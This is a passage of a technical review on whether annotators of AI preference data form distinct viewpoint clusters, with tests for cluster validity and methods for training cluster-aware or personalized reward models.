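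PRISM is the only one of the six datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies, as annotators do for reward models, and its results are too noisy to use. The researchers kept only the first turn of each conversation, which left about six choices per person. They also compared each person's chosen reply with the next highest rated one, which is often the hardest comparison to predict. Knowing a person's other choices improved predictions by only 0.009, and the losses used to calculate that improvement had 95% margins of error of about 0.004 to 0.006. The improvement is so small and uncertain that percentages of it are unreliable, which is how two clusters could appear to keep 131% of it. The method has worked on safety judgements and survey answers, but nobody has shown that it finds clusters in ordinary preference labels.

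### Measuring what each person prefers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start with the answers instead of the people. Their method finds the ways in which pairs of answers differ, then estimates how each difference affects people's choices:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
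2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few features. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe the feature in words. Then have another model use the description to judge 300 other pairs, and discard the description if these judgements don't match the feature's values.
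4. Fit a logistic regression to find which features predict people's choices when the difference in length is held constant.

The developer doesn't have to guess in advance what people care about. Across five of the seven datasets studied, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.766 for a reward model that can't be interpreted this way. In a sample of 5,000 choices from the Community Alignment dataset, 60% of annotators' written explanations of their choices matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

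Community Alignment includes annotator identifiers, so Movva and colleagues could also measure how much people differ on each feature. For annotator a, the model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_a z + γℓ)

where z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The intercept α and the weight on length γ are numbers that the model estimates. Each annotator has their own weight β_a, and the model assumes that these weights follow a bell curve with average β and standard deviation τ. A larger τ means that people differ more.

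These are the five features on which people differed most. The last column is the share of people whose weight has the opposite sign to the average weight. The first figure is the researchers' estimate, and the others follow from β and τ.

| Feature of the answer | Average weight β | Spread τ | Opposite to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
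| Practical suggestions, not ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

People differed by far the most over layout. For someone whose preference for prose is one standard deviation below average, a one-standard-deviation increase in the prose feature multiplies the odds of choosing an answer by 0.45. For someone one standard deviation above average, it multiplies the odds by 1.05, so that person has almost no preference either way.

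The other three features sound more like values, but their names can mislead. Sustainability had a strongly negative effect on people's choices, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that people disliked answers that brought up sustainability mainly because it wasn't relevant to what they had asked. A negative weight on this feature may therefore reflect a dislike of digressions more than indifference to the environment.

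Learning each annotator's taste in layout improved predictions only slightly. The researchers first fitted shared weights to annotators with few labels, then used up to 16 conversations from each of the other annotators to estimate a personal weight on prose versus lists. This raised AUC on their remaining conversations by at most 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose answers differed strongly in layout worked better than choosing at random.

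This method finds the subjects people disagree about, but it doesn't put people into clusters. A developer could make a table of each annotator's weights and run k-means on it, as Polis does with votes, but the weights would need to be reliable. Movva and colleagues say that Community Alignment has too little data per annotator to estimate many weights at once. PRISM has the same problem, since weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations hardly correlated with weights estimated from the other half. Mixture models avoid estimating each annotator's weights separately by learning the groups and each group's weights together during training.

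The model also assumes that annotators' preferences follow a bell curve. If 18% of annotators strongly preferred prose and everyone else strongly preferred lists, the model would still produce an average and a spread, and a developer who looked only at these numbers wouldn't notice the two groups.

### Whether demographic groups would do instead

Many companies already record annotators' age, country or politics, so grouping annotators by these would be simpler. Sorensen and colleagues compared their clusters with groups based on single demographic questions. The table gives the usable information from each grouping.

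| Dataset | Best single question | From that question | From all questions together | From 2 clusters | From 4 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Political ideology | 0.091 | 0.128 | 0.088 | 0.109 |
| DICES | Country | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.093 |
| Hate speech | Importance of religion | 0.010 | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.029 |

On DICES, demographics predicted almost nothing, and the four clusters cut across every demographic group the dataset records. On OpinionQA, two clusters predicted answers about as well as ideology and largely reproduced it, with one consisting almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals. Four clusters did better than ideology alone, but all the demographic questions together did better than eight clusters (0.128 compared with 0.121). Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, calls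 the clusters "far more predictive" than demographic groupings of the same size, which is true of DICES but too strong for OpinionQA.

Ideology is also more like a stated opinion than a fact about someone's background. The OpinionQA questions that Sorensen and colleagues classed as value questions gave 0.106 together, while the identity questions gave only 0.015.

The comparison favours the clusters in one respect, because the method uses some of a new person's own labels to assign them to a cluster, while the demographic models use none. A developer who has no labels from someone can't assign that person to a cluster, but demographics are a poor substitute if they predict so little.

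In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether demographics help predict people's judgements. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had made 147,297 judgements about the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. They then trained a language model to predict each judgement from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an identifier for the annotator.

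When the test used new texts but annotators seen in training, demographics helped a little and annotator identifiers helped much more. Adding demographics to the identifiers made no substantial difference. When the test used new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. This suggests the model had not learned how people of a certain age or education tend to judge texts, since that should have helped with new annotators too.

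To explain the difference, the researchers looked at which annotators benefited. Predictions improved most for those whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and did not improve consistently for those with common combinations. The model was apparently using rare combinations to identify individuals. A developer who tests demographic groups only on annotators already in the training data could therefore mistake this effect for evidence that a group shares a viewpoint.

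These results agree with a 2023 study by Orlikowski and other colleagues, which also found that adding demographics to identifiers didn't improve predictions. They connected this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual is like from their group's average. But Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identifiers did.

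Demographic groups can still differ on average. Movva and colleagues found that the weight annotators gave to sustainability varied with their politics and country, and the weight they gave to prose versus lists varied with their age, gender and education. Such differences can be statistically clear but nearly useless for prediction. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer answer A. With 1,000 people in each group, this difference would almost never arise by chance, but a developer who predicted each person's choice from their group would be right only 55% of the time.

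Demographics are still useful for checking who is in each cluster. If nearly everyone from one country ends up in the same cluster, the developer should find out whether they share a viewpoint or understood the instructions differently from everyone else.

### Separating values from strictness and style

The clearest evidence of shared values comes from OpinionQA, where the clusters follow political ideology, but its respondents were answering survey questions rather than judging a model. The DICES clusters mostly reflect how strict the raters are, and the largest difference in Community Alignment is in layout preferences. A developer should find out which kind of difference a cluster represents, because each calls for a different response.

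Clusters that differ only in strictness may not need separate reward models. Suppose raters in one cluster call a conversation unsafe when its harm is above 3 out of 10, and raters in another only when it is above 7. They would disagree about whether a conversation at 5 is unsafe, but they would agree that it is safer than one at 8. A single reward model for safety could serve both clusters, with a different threshold for each.

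To check for this, the developer can compare how often each cluster calls different kinds of content unsafe. Here are two invented results:

| Content | Lenient cluster | Strict cluster, same order | Strict cluster, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Sexual content | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Dangerous advice | 60% | 90% | 70% |

If two clusters rank content by severity in the same order, they may differ only in how severe content must be before they label it "unsafe". If the orders differ, the clusters disagree about which content is worse, and a single safety score can't represent both. The developer can also subtract each annotator's overall rate of "unsafe" labels before clustering, so that strictness alone is less likely to determine the groups.

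The clustering needs a similar correction for tastes in length and layout. The developer can estimate each annotator's tastes, use them to predict every choice, and cluster people by how their actual choices differ from the predictions. If someone who loves lists had a 90% chance of choosing a list and did so, that choice reveals little else about them, but if they chose the prose answer, something in its content probably outweighed the layout.

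This correction can also remove real differences in values. Blunt answers tend to be short, so adjusting for a preference for brevity removes part of a preference for bluntness. It is safer to collect a few dozen new core pairs whose answers match in length and layout but take different stances, then check whether people in the same cluster still make similar choices.

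## Deciding how many viewpoints there are and whether they are real

After a developer corrects for style and strictness, a clustering algorithm will still split the data by whatever differences remain. In the earlier bell-curve example, splitting a single continuous population in the middle explained 64% (2/π) of its variance, though the population contained no groups.

The same cut doesn't explain much more of the variance when the groups are real. If two equal-sized groups have averages 2 within-group standard deviations apart, it explains 68%, and at 4 standard deviations it explains 81%.

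A low share of explained variance also proves little. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, showed that with many dimensions, the best split of a single bell-shaped population into two clusters explains 2/π (about 64%) of the variance along the population's longest direction. If that direction holds 10% of the total variance, the split explains 6.4% of the total.

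The silhouette score has a similar weakness. It measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, and researchers often take 0.5 or more as evidence of clusters. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, found no false alarms at that threshold in 100 simulated datasets with two unrelated features. But a single bell curve in one dimension, split in the middle into two clusters, scores about 0.55, so the threshold gives false alarms when people differ mainly in one respect, such as strictness.

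The six tests below start with those that need no new data.

### Comparing with one continuous population

The first test is whether the clusters are tighter than the same algorithm would find in a population without groups. Helgeson and Bair measure tightness with the cluster index, which is the share of variance left inside the clusters. Their test works as follows:

1. Cluster the real data and calculate the index.
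2. Smooth the distribution of each feature just enough to leave one peak.
3. Simulate a dataset from the smoothed distributions and restore the correlations between features.
4. Cluster the simulated data in the same way and calculate its index.
5. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose index is at least as low as the real one. (The formula printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

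A preference label has only two values, so smoothing it makes little sense. A developer can instead fit a model that gives each annotator a position on a few continuous scales, then simulate labels from that model with the same number of labels per annotator and the same missing labels as the real data.

With 200 annotators on one accurately measured scale, a single bell curve would give an index between about 0.32 and 0.41 in 95% of simulations. Two groups 4 standard deviations apart would give about 0.19, a clear pass, while groups 2 standard deviations apart would give 0.32, which is borderline. Two equal groups that close together form a single peak, so a developer could not tell them from a continuous range by looking for a gap.

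### Predicting new labels and new annotators

The developer next fits the clusters on, say, 150 of the 200 annotators and assigns each of the other 50 to a cluster using half of their labels. Three models then predict the other half: one trained on everybody, one trained on the annotator's own cluster and one trained on another cluster. The clusters pass this test if the own-cluster model clearly beats both others. If all three do equally well, the clusters are no use for training. The test labels should come from prompts that don't appear in any annotator's training labels, because otherwise a model can memorize which answer won.

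Groups made by slicing up a bell curve can also pass this test, because cautious people differ from incautious ones even without a gap between them. Passing shows that the differences are worth modelling, but not that people fall into separate groups.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that modelling annotators' personal preferences did not improve accuracy on real preference labels. It split each annotator's preferences into a shared part and a personal part, using 200 annotators from Community Alignment with a median of 225 pairs each. Removing every personal part changed accuracy on held-out labels by −0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19 across runs. The personal parts gave no gain even for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs. For new annotators with five labels each, adding a personal part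 lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, one person's fitted preferences predicted another person's choices about as well as their own.

Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could detect distinct groups of users. When they planted two groups with opposite preferences in PRISM's answer pairs, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method would probably have detected groups that were this strongly opposed. It might have missed weaker ones, since even in favourable synthetic data it matched only about half of the users to their own preferences. The result also depends on one reward model's representation of the answers. It is compatible with the earlier finding that Community Alignment's annotators differ over prose and lists, because using those differences barely improved prediction.

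A second negative result comes from *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026). On PRISM, models trained with profiles based on people's behaviour did not predict choices meaningfully better than models trained with stereotyped, synthetic profiles.

High accuracy on held-out labels can also result from a coding error. While repeating an earlier method, Eldagla and colleagues found that its code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. The model learned to tell them apart by the brackets. Once both kinds of answer had the same format, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. Testing on held-out data can't expose such an error, because the held-out answers have the same formatting difference.

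### Repeating the analysis on random halves

The developer can split the annotators into random halves, cluster each half separately, and then assign all 200 people to both sets of clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the two results agree. It counts the pairs of people who are together in both results and corrects for chance:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

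Suppose one half puts six annotators into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the other half puts them into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Six people form 15 pairs. The first result puts 6 pairs together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. By chance we would expect 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The maximum is the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5. The ARI is therefore

(4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two results treat 10 of the 15 pairs (67%) alike, but their ARI is only 0.32 because it corrects for chance agreement.

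The ARI can be high even when the population has no groups. If the 200 annotators form a single bell curve and are measured accurately, the clusterings from the two halves will divide them at nearly the same point, and the ARI will be about 0.7. Two equal groups 4 standard deviations apart would give about 0.97. The developer should therefore compare the real ARI with the ARI from the first test's simulated data, not with zero.

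*Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) reports five clusters of online learners. The clusters reappeared almost perfectly in resampled data, although many learners were not well separated from neighbouring clusters.

*Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of theme-park visitors, reran its algorithm on the same data from different random starting points. This is a much weaker test, because it shows only that the algorithm reaches the same answer each time.

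The items need splitting too. If people cluster differently on the two halves of the core pairs, they share opinions on particular subjects rather than a viewpoint that carries over from one subject to another. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a bootstrap that resamples items and raters together, which shows how much a result depends on the items and raters that happened to be sampled.

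### Changing the method and the items

The number of groups Polis reports can depend heavily on the method used to find them. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the new number matched the reported one in only 70 of 112 conversations. It was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Different random starts almost always gave identical results, but Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes.

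Polis also always divides participants into two to five groups, so it can't report just one. It reported two in 85 of 114 conversations. Because two is the minimum, the two groups that Huang and colleagues found with Polis among 1,002 Americans are not evidence that the participants formed groups at all.

Other methods also fix the number of viewpoints in advance. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sets it to the smallest number of labels on any item, so collecting another label for every item would add another "perspective".

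A developer can vary several parts of Polis's method. Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that its principal components analysis is not designed for yes-or-no data. The developer could instead fit a mixture model only to the votes people cast, which also avoids filling in missing votes. The developer should also repeat the clustering with one topic left out at a time. If the clusters are real, most people should stay grouped with the same people, and the same kinds of answer should divide the groups. If a cluster disappears when the medical prompts are left out, it reflected only a disagreement about medical answers.

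### Removing length, style and strictness

The developer then applies the earlier corrections for length, layout and strictness and repeats the tests. If a cluster disappears, it probably reflected raters' taste in length or layout, or how strict they were. The remaining clusters also need to predict choices between answers of matched length and layout.

Average preferences can't replace a check for distinct viewpoints. In Community Alignment, annotators chose the answer with more words in only 51% of 66,540 held-out pairs. That could mean nobody cares about length, or that people who like long answers cancel out those who like short ones.

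The clusters in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) probably reflect how strict the annotators were. The three English-language clusters labelled texts as sexist 22%, 44% and 64% of the time. For Spanish, the silhouette score favoured two clusters, but the researchers chose three because using two put annotators with rates from 7% to 89% in the same cluster. The clusters could easily be divisions of a continuous range of strictness.

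It can be hard to tell whether raters hold different standards or apply the same one more or less strictly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts scored a chatbot's answers on mental health. Rater A's scores averaged 0.55 points higher than Rater C's on a five-point scale, but 1.69 points higher on boundaries and disclaimers. The paper attributes this to different frameworks, and the uneven gap supports that view. But C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4 for boundaries. A difference this regular could also arise if C demanded more for each score.

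C also gave the highest harm scores, on a scale where high is bad. A developer who subtracted each rater's average without first reversing that scale would mistake C's severity about harm for leniency. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) more cautiously gives each rater a separate severity scale, rather than assuming that a score means the same thing to everyone.

### Asking the annotators

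Finally, the developer can show people all the viewpoint descriptions in random order, without saying which one the analysis assigned to them, and ask them to pick the closest or answer "none of these". This is a better test than showing people one description and asking "Does this describe you?", because a vague, flattering description suits nearly everyone.

Someone guessing among three descriptions would pick the one for their assigned cluster a third of the time. If all 30 people guessed, 15 or more would choose correctly only about 4% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for that result. If people in every cluster prefer the same description, it is probably too general or too flattering.

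People can also adjust their view of themselves to fit what they are shown. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants compared their ratings of their own personality with an AI system's, and in 24% of evaluations they settled on a rating between the two. The developer should therefore collect people's choices before showing them their cluster or past labels.

People can't settle small differences either. *Value Faces* (2026) tested only the largest differences its system had inferred about each person, because self-report may not detect subtle ones. If annotators can't choose between two similar descriptions, that is weak evidence against the clusters but a good reason not to present them as separate viewpoints.

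Researchers can go back to annotators even after a long time. For *PRISM-X*, 530 of PRISM's participants returned two years later. Sorensen and colleagues left to future work the question of how well people feel their value profiles represent them.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Prediction often keeps improving as the number of clusters grows, as it did with value profiles. This would happen even if people's values varied continuously and there were no correct number of clusters to find. For example, dividing a bell curve into five parts instead of two raises the share of variance explained from 64% to 92%.

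Researchers often choose the number of viewpoints by fitting several models and picking the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that is lower for models that fit well and are simple. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used the BIC to choose four classes of people. But the BIC compares only the models the researcher fits, and a model with several classes may score best among them even when the data come from one smooth but lopsided distribution. In Dalmaijer and colleagues' simulations, picking the highest silhouette score gave the true number of clusters more often than picking the lowest BIC. However, the silhouette score can't be used to decide between one cluster and two.

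A developer can instead try one cluster, then two, three and so on, and keep the largest number whose last cluster improves held-out predictions by clearly more than it does in the simulated continuous data. Here is an invented example, where each figure is the fall in average −ln(probability) from adding the last cluster:

| Clusters | Improvement in the real data | Improvement in simulated continuous data |
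|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The real data support three clusters. Adding the third helps far more than it would in a continuous population, and adding the fourth helps almost not at all. Adding the second helps slightly less than it would in a continuous population, which can happen when there are three groups and two clusters have to merge some of them. A developer who stopped after testing two clusters would have missed the groups. If the two columns had looked alike, the number of clusters would have been a choice of convenience, and the developer should have reported it that way. The improvement should also be larger than its standard error, calculated across annotators because labels from the same person are not independent.

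### Confirming a small minority

This rule can miss a small group, because a cluster that helps only 5% of people hardly changes the average. Such a group may also be the most important one to find. In the example below, its members lower the pooled choice rate only from 80% to 77% on the pairs where they disagree with everyone else, so a single reward model will barely reflect their preferences.

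Suppose 10 of the 200 annotators hold a minority viewpoint, and everyone labels the 100 core pairs. On 80 pairs, both groups favor the same answer, and each annotator picks it 80% of the time. On the other 20, each minority member picks the answer opposite to the majority's favored one 80% of the time. After subtracting each pair's average label, the labels of two minority members have a correlation of about 0.29.

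By the earlier formula, the group stands out from noise because (10 − 1) × 0.29, or 2.6, is greater than √(200/100), or 1.4. If the group disagreed on only 10 pairs, the correlation would be 0.17 and it would barely pass.

Splitting the annotators makes the group much harder to detect. It stands out in both halves only if each half of 100 people contains at least five of its ten members, which requires an even split. The chance of that is 25%, so a developer who requires the group to appear in both halves would usually reject a real viewpoint.

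It is better to split the pairs. The developer first looks for the group using all 200 people and half of the pairs. If the divisive pairs are evenly spread, the group should still stand out (2.6 against a threshold of 2.0). The developer then checks whether the same people agree with each other on the other half. If they had nothing in common, the average correlation among ten people would be within about 0.04 of zero, so the expected 0.29 would be easy to distinguish from chance. However, because 2.6 is so close to the threshold, the analysis may miss some members or include a few outsiders.

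This would confirm that these ten people share a viewpoint, but it wouldn't show how common the viewpoint is elsewhere. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 people per expected group, which means 400 to 600 randomly chosen annotators for a 5% minority. A short screening test can find more people who hold the minority view. The developer could have 400 new people judge ten of the divisive pairs, then select anyone who takes the minority side at least six times. This should find about 19 of the 20 minority members and only two or three others.

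Greater separation between groups makes them easier to detect than adding more people does. In Dalmaijer and colleagues' simulations with 160 people, k-means detected a 10% minority in 3% of datasets when the groups were 3 standard deviations apart, rising to 59% at 4 and 100% at 5. Collecting more labels per person increases the separation by reducing noise. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a classifier identified which annotator had written an explanation 57% of the time from one example and 96% from the average of 50.

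Accuracy for each cluster is useful here too, because overall accuracy can hide a large gain for a small group. In the example, a model trained on the minority's preferences would raise accuracy for its members from 68% to 80%, but overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. *P-GenRM* (2026) grouped PRISM's users and reports accuracies from 58% to 75% across the groups. Its smallest group had 18 samples, too few to measure accuracy to within 20 points.

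### Clusters or continuous differences

The developer can test whether annotators fall into real groups or lie along a range by comparing two models on held-out labels. One model uses only each annotator's cluster, and the other uses the annotator's position on one or more continuous scales. Both should estimate these from the same training labels. The second model should predict only slightly better if the groups are real, but much better if annotators lie along a range, because cutting a bell curve in half leaves 36% of the variance inside the halves.

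Psychologists use a more formal test, called taxometric analysis, to find out whether a trait is a category or a dimension (Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues, 2025, *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*). One version simulates both categorical and dimensional data and checks which resembles the real data more closely. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* used this test after its clusters of children with autism or ADHD looked like levels of severity.

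According to *Categories or dimensions?*, a review of psychological tests for whether people differ by category or by degree, clustering algorithms impose categories instead of testing for them, and common methods find too many clusters in realistic data. Taxometric studies of adult mental health have supported differences of degree for most conditions. Preferences about AI answers may not follow this pattern, but a developer should probably assume that they vary by degree until evidence shows separate groups.

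A continuous description is better when people differ mainly in degree, such as in how much caution or length they prefer, or when many of them fall between clusters. It avoids treating two nearly identical people differently because they fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary. Clusters are better when the gaps between groups are clear, or when people choose between combinations of priorities that can't be placed on a common scale. Clusters are also easier to describe to the people concerned. A developer may reasonably use them for that purpose alone, as long as nobody takes them as evidence that the population is really divided into those groups.

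### A checklist for reviewers

| What to ask for | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| How often annotators repeat their own labels | No repeated items, or little stable disagreement to explain |
| A comparison with simulated data from one continuous population | Only variance explained, a silhouette score or a plot |
| The result for one cluster | The method could return only two or more |
| Predictions for new annotators on new prompts | Another cluster's model, or the pooled one, does just as well |
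| A planted group that the method recovers | A negative result without evidence that the method could have found anything |
| The ARI across random halves, for real and simulated data | A high ARI with nothing to compare it to |
| Results from another method and other items | The number of clusters or their members change |
| Results after correcting for length, layout and strictness | The clusters differ mainly in their rate of "yes" or "unsafe" labels |
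| The size, number of labels and accuracy of each cluster | Only an overall average, or a cluster with a handful of people |
| Annotators' blind choices between the descriptions | People choose no better than chance, or all choose the same one |
| A comparison with continuous scales | The scales predict better and the report still calls the clusters "types" |
| Every number of clusters and every method the developer tried | Only the preferred result appears |

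## Training reward models that take clusters into account

A developer whose clusters pass these tests can use them in training. The simplest design trains one reward model per cluster. More flexible designs learn the clusters during training, give each annotator their own mix of a few shared rewards, or model the overall pattern of disagreement without grouping annotators. Some of these designs do very well on simulated people, but their gains on real preference labels have been small or hard to reproduce.

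### One reward model for each cluster

If the clusters are fixed in advance, the training loss hardly changes. It is

loss = −Σ ln σ(r_c(x, y⁺) − r_c(x, y⁻))

where the sum runs over all labels, x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and c is the cluster of the annotator who gave the label. As before, σ turns a score gap into a probability. Each reward model learns only from its own cluster, so the data must include annotator identifiers and a cluster for every annotator. Halpern and colleagues, in their survey, describe this as the typical way to train several rewards, with clusters that come from demographics or from inferred preferences.

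The clusters can share every layer of one reward model except the last, which turns an answer's embedding into a score. Each cluster gets its own last layer, called an output head. An embedding often has about 4,000 numbers, so each additional cluster adds only about 4,000 weights. Labels from every cluster train the shared layers, so the model doesn't have to learn what a factual error looks like from a small cluster's labels alone.

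The main drawback is that each cluster has fewer labels. In the earlier project with 200 annotators and 60,000 labels, a cluster with 5% of the annotators has 3,000. Suppose its members prefer blunt answers 70% of the time, compared with 64% for all annotators. The pooled rate is then off by 6 percentage points for this cluster. An estimate from m of the cluster's own labels on pairs that differ in bluntness has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/m), which falls below 6 points once m is about 60. If the cluster differed from the pool by only 2 points, it would need about 525 of these labels to match the pooled rate's accuracy. A developer can compromise by penalizing each cluster's head for differing from a shared head, which keeps clusters with few labels close to the average.

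A new user labels a few pairs, and the developer chooses the cluster whose reward model gives those labels the highest probability. A user who has labelled nothing gets the pooled model.

In the DICES results, clusters improved predictions of real people's safety judgements, but those predictions came from written value profiles, not separate reward models. Neither of the two recent comparisons of personalized reward models described below tests a separate model for each cluster, so they don't show how much this would improve predictions of ordinary preference labels.

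### Learning the clusters and rewards together

A mixture model treats each annotator's cluster as unknown and learns it along with the rewards. With K clusters, the likelihood of the data is

L = ∏ₐ Σₖ πₖ ∏ᵢ pₖ(i)

where πₖ is the share of annotators in cluster k, the last product runs over annotator a's labels, and pₖ(i) is the probability that cluster k's reward model gives to label i. The loss is −ln L. All of one annotator's labels are multiplied together before the sum over clusters, because they all come from the same person. This is why the method needs annotator identifiers, though it doesn't need to know anything else about the annotators.

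Developers usually fit such a model by expectation–maximisation (EM), which repeats two steps:

1. **Expectation step.** Calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each cluster, using the current rewards:

   γₐₖ = πₖ ∏ᵢ pₖ(i) / Σⱼ πⱼ ∏ᵢ pⱼ(i)

2. **Maximisation step.** Set each πₖ to the average of γₐₖ over annotators. Then retrain each reward model on everyone's labels, with annotator a's labels weighted by γₐₖ.

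Suppose the clusters have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and an annotator has given five labels. The first cluster's reward model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.7, and the second gives each 0.5. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first cluster is

0.6 × 0.7⁵ / (0.6 × 0.7⁵ + 0.4 × 0.5⁵) = 0.1008 / (0.1008 + 0.0125) = 0.89

In the next maximisation step, this annotator's labels count 0.89 towards the first reward model and 0.11 towards the second.

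This annotator is unusually easy to place because all five choices matched the first cluster's favoured answer. A member of that cluster would do this only 17% of the time. With three matches out of five, the probability of belonging to the cluster would be 0.60, the same as before seeing any labels. A typical member would need about 20 labels, 14 of them matches, to reach the same 0.89. New users are assigned by the same formula with the rewards held fixed, so five labels are often too few to place them.

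Many labels can cause the opposite problem, where the model assigns an annotator to one cluster with near certainty even though both fit almost equally well. Suppose the typical probability per label is 0.62 under the first cluster and 0.60 under the second. After 300 labels, the model will put this person in the first cluster with a probability above 0.9999. This probability reflects only which cluster fits better, so it can be high even when neither fits well. Developers can find people between clusters by comparing the average probability per label under each cluster instead.

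The assignments can also depend on where EM starts. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which uses EM to model how users label, cites the standard result that no round lowers the likelihood and that, under mild conditions, EM reaches a stationary point. That point may not be the best solution. For example, if every cluster starts with the same reward model, each annotator's cluster probabilities equal the cluster shares, retraining produces identical models again, and EM only ever learns a single pooled reward. Developers should run EM from many starting points and check whether the same annotators are grouped together each time.

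A large reward model can also memorize its training labels. If it gives each memorized label a probability of 0.95 and the other cluster's model gives it 0.5, five labels multiply the odds of the existing assignment by about 25, so annotators stay in their initial clusters. Calculating the assignments from labels kept out of the latest round of training avoids this.

The method is older than RLHF. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes its use for rankings and cites a 2008 algorithm by Gormley and Murphy for the maximisation step. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) applied it to direct preference optimisation, learning a separate language model for each type of user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one. Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds considerable complexity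 and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

*RE-PO* (2025) applied EM-style updates to data from real annotators, but used them to estimate each annotator's reliability rather than to find clusters. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators in its training data, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 36.7% with standard direct preference optimisation to 41.1% with RE-PO. A Mistral model's rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. In each case, a single model serves everybody. An annotator with unusual values could receive a low reliability score, so a model that is better on average may represent that person less well.

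### Personal weights on shared rewards

Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe) lets people fall between clusters. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a few basis rewards R₁, ..., R_B that everyone shares, and give each annotator a set of weights on them. The score for annotator a is

rₐ(x, y) = Σ_b wₐ_b R_b(x, y)

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over each annotator's labels and then summed over annotators, so someone with 10 labels has as much influence as someone with 1,000. If every annotator had one weight of 1 and the rest 0, this would be the same as having one output head per cluster.

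Suppose the basis rewards are candour and caution, and a blunt answer scores 2 points above a gentle one on candour but 1 point below it on caution. For someone who weights candour at 0.8 and caution at 0.2, the blunt answer scores 1.4 points higher overall, and they would choose it 80% of the time. For someone with the weights reversed, it scores 0.4 points lower, and they would choose it 40% of the time.

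LoRe needs annotator identifiers, but no clusters or demographics. For a new user, the developer keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the weights to that person's labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes refitting the weights in this way whenever society's values change, using new annotators' answers to a selection of the original questions. It also allows negative weights, which can represent a person who dislikes what a basis reward favours. This would suit annotators at the opposite end of a factor, such as JP5 in the Lipset data. Freedman demonstrated the method on simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so it remains untested on real changes in opinion.

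### Learned positions

Two methods from 2024 are the usual points of comparison. In variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, a network called an encoder reads an annotator's labelled pairs and produces a position z, which is a short list of numbers. The reward model then scores answers using both the answer and z. The loss has two parts:

loss = −Σ ln σ(r(y⁺, z) − r(y⁻, z)) + β × (divergence from a standard distribution)

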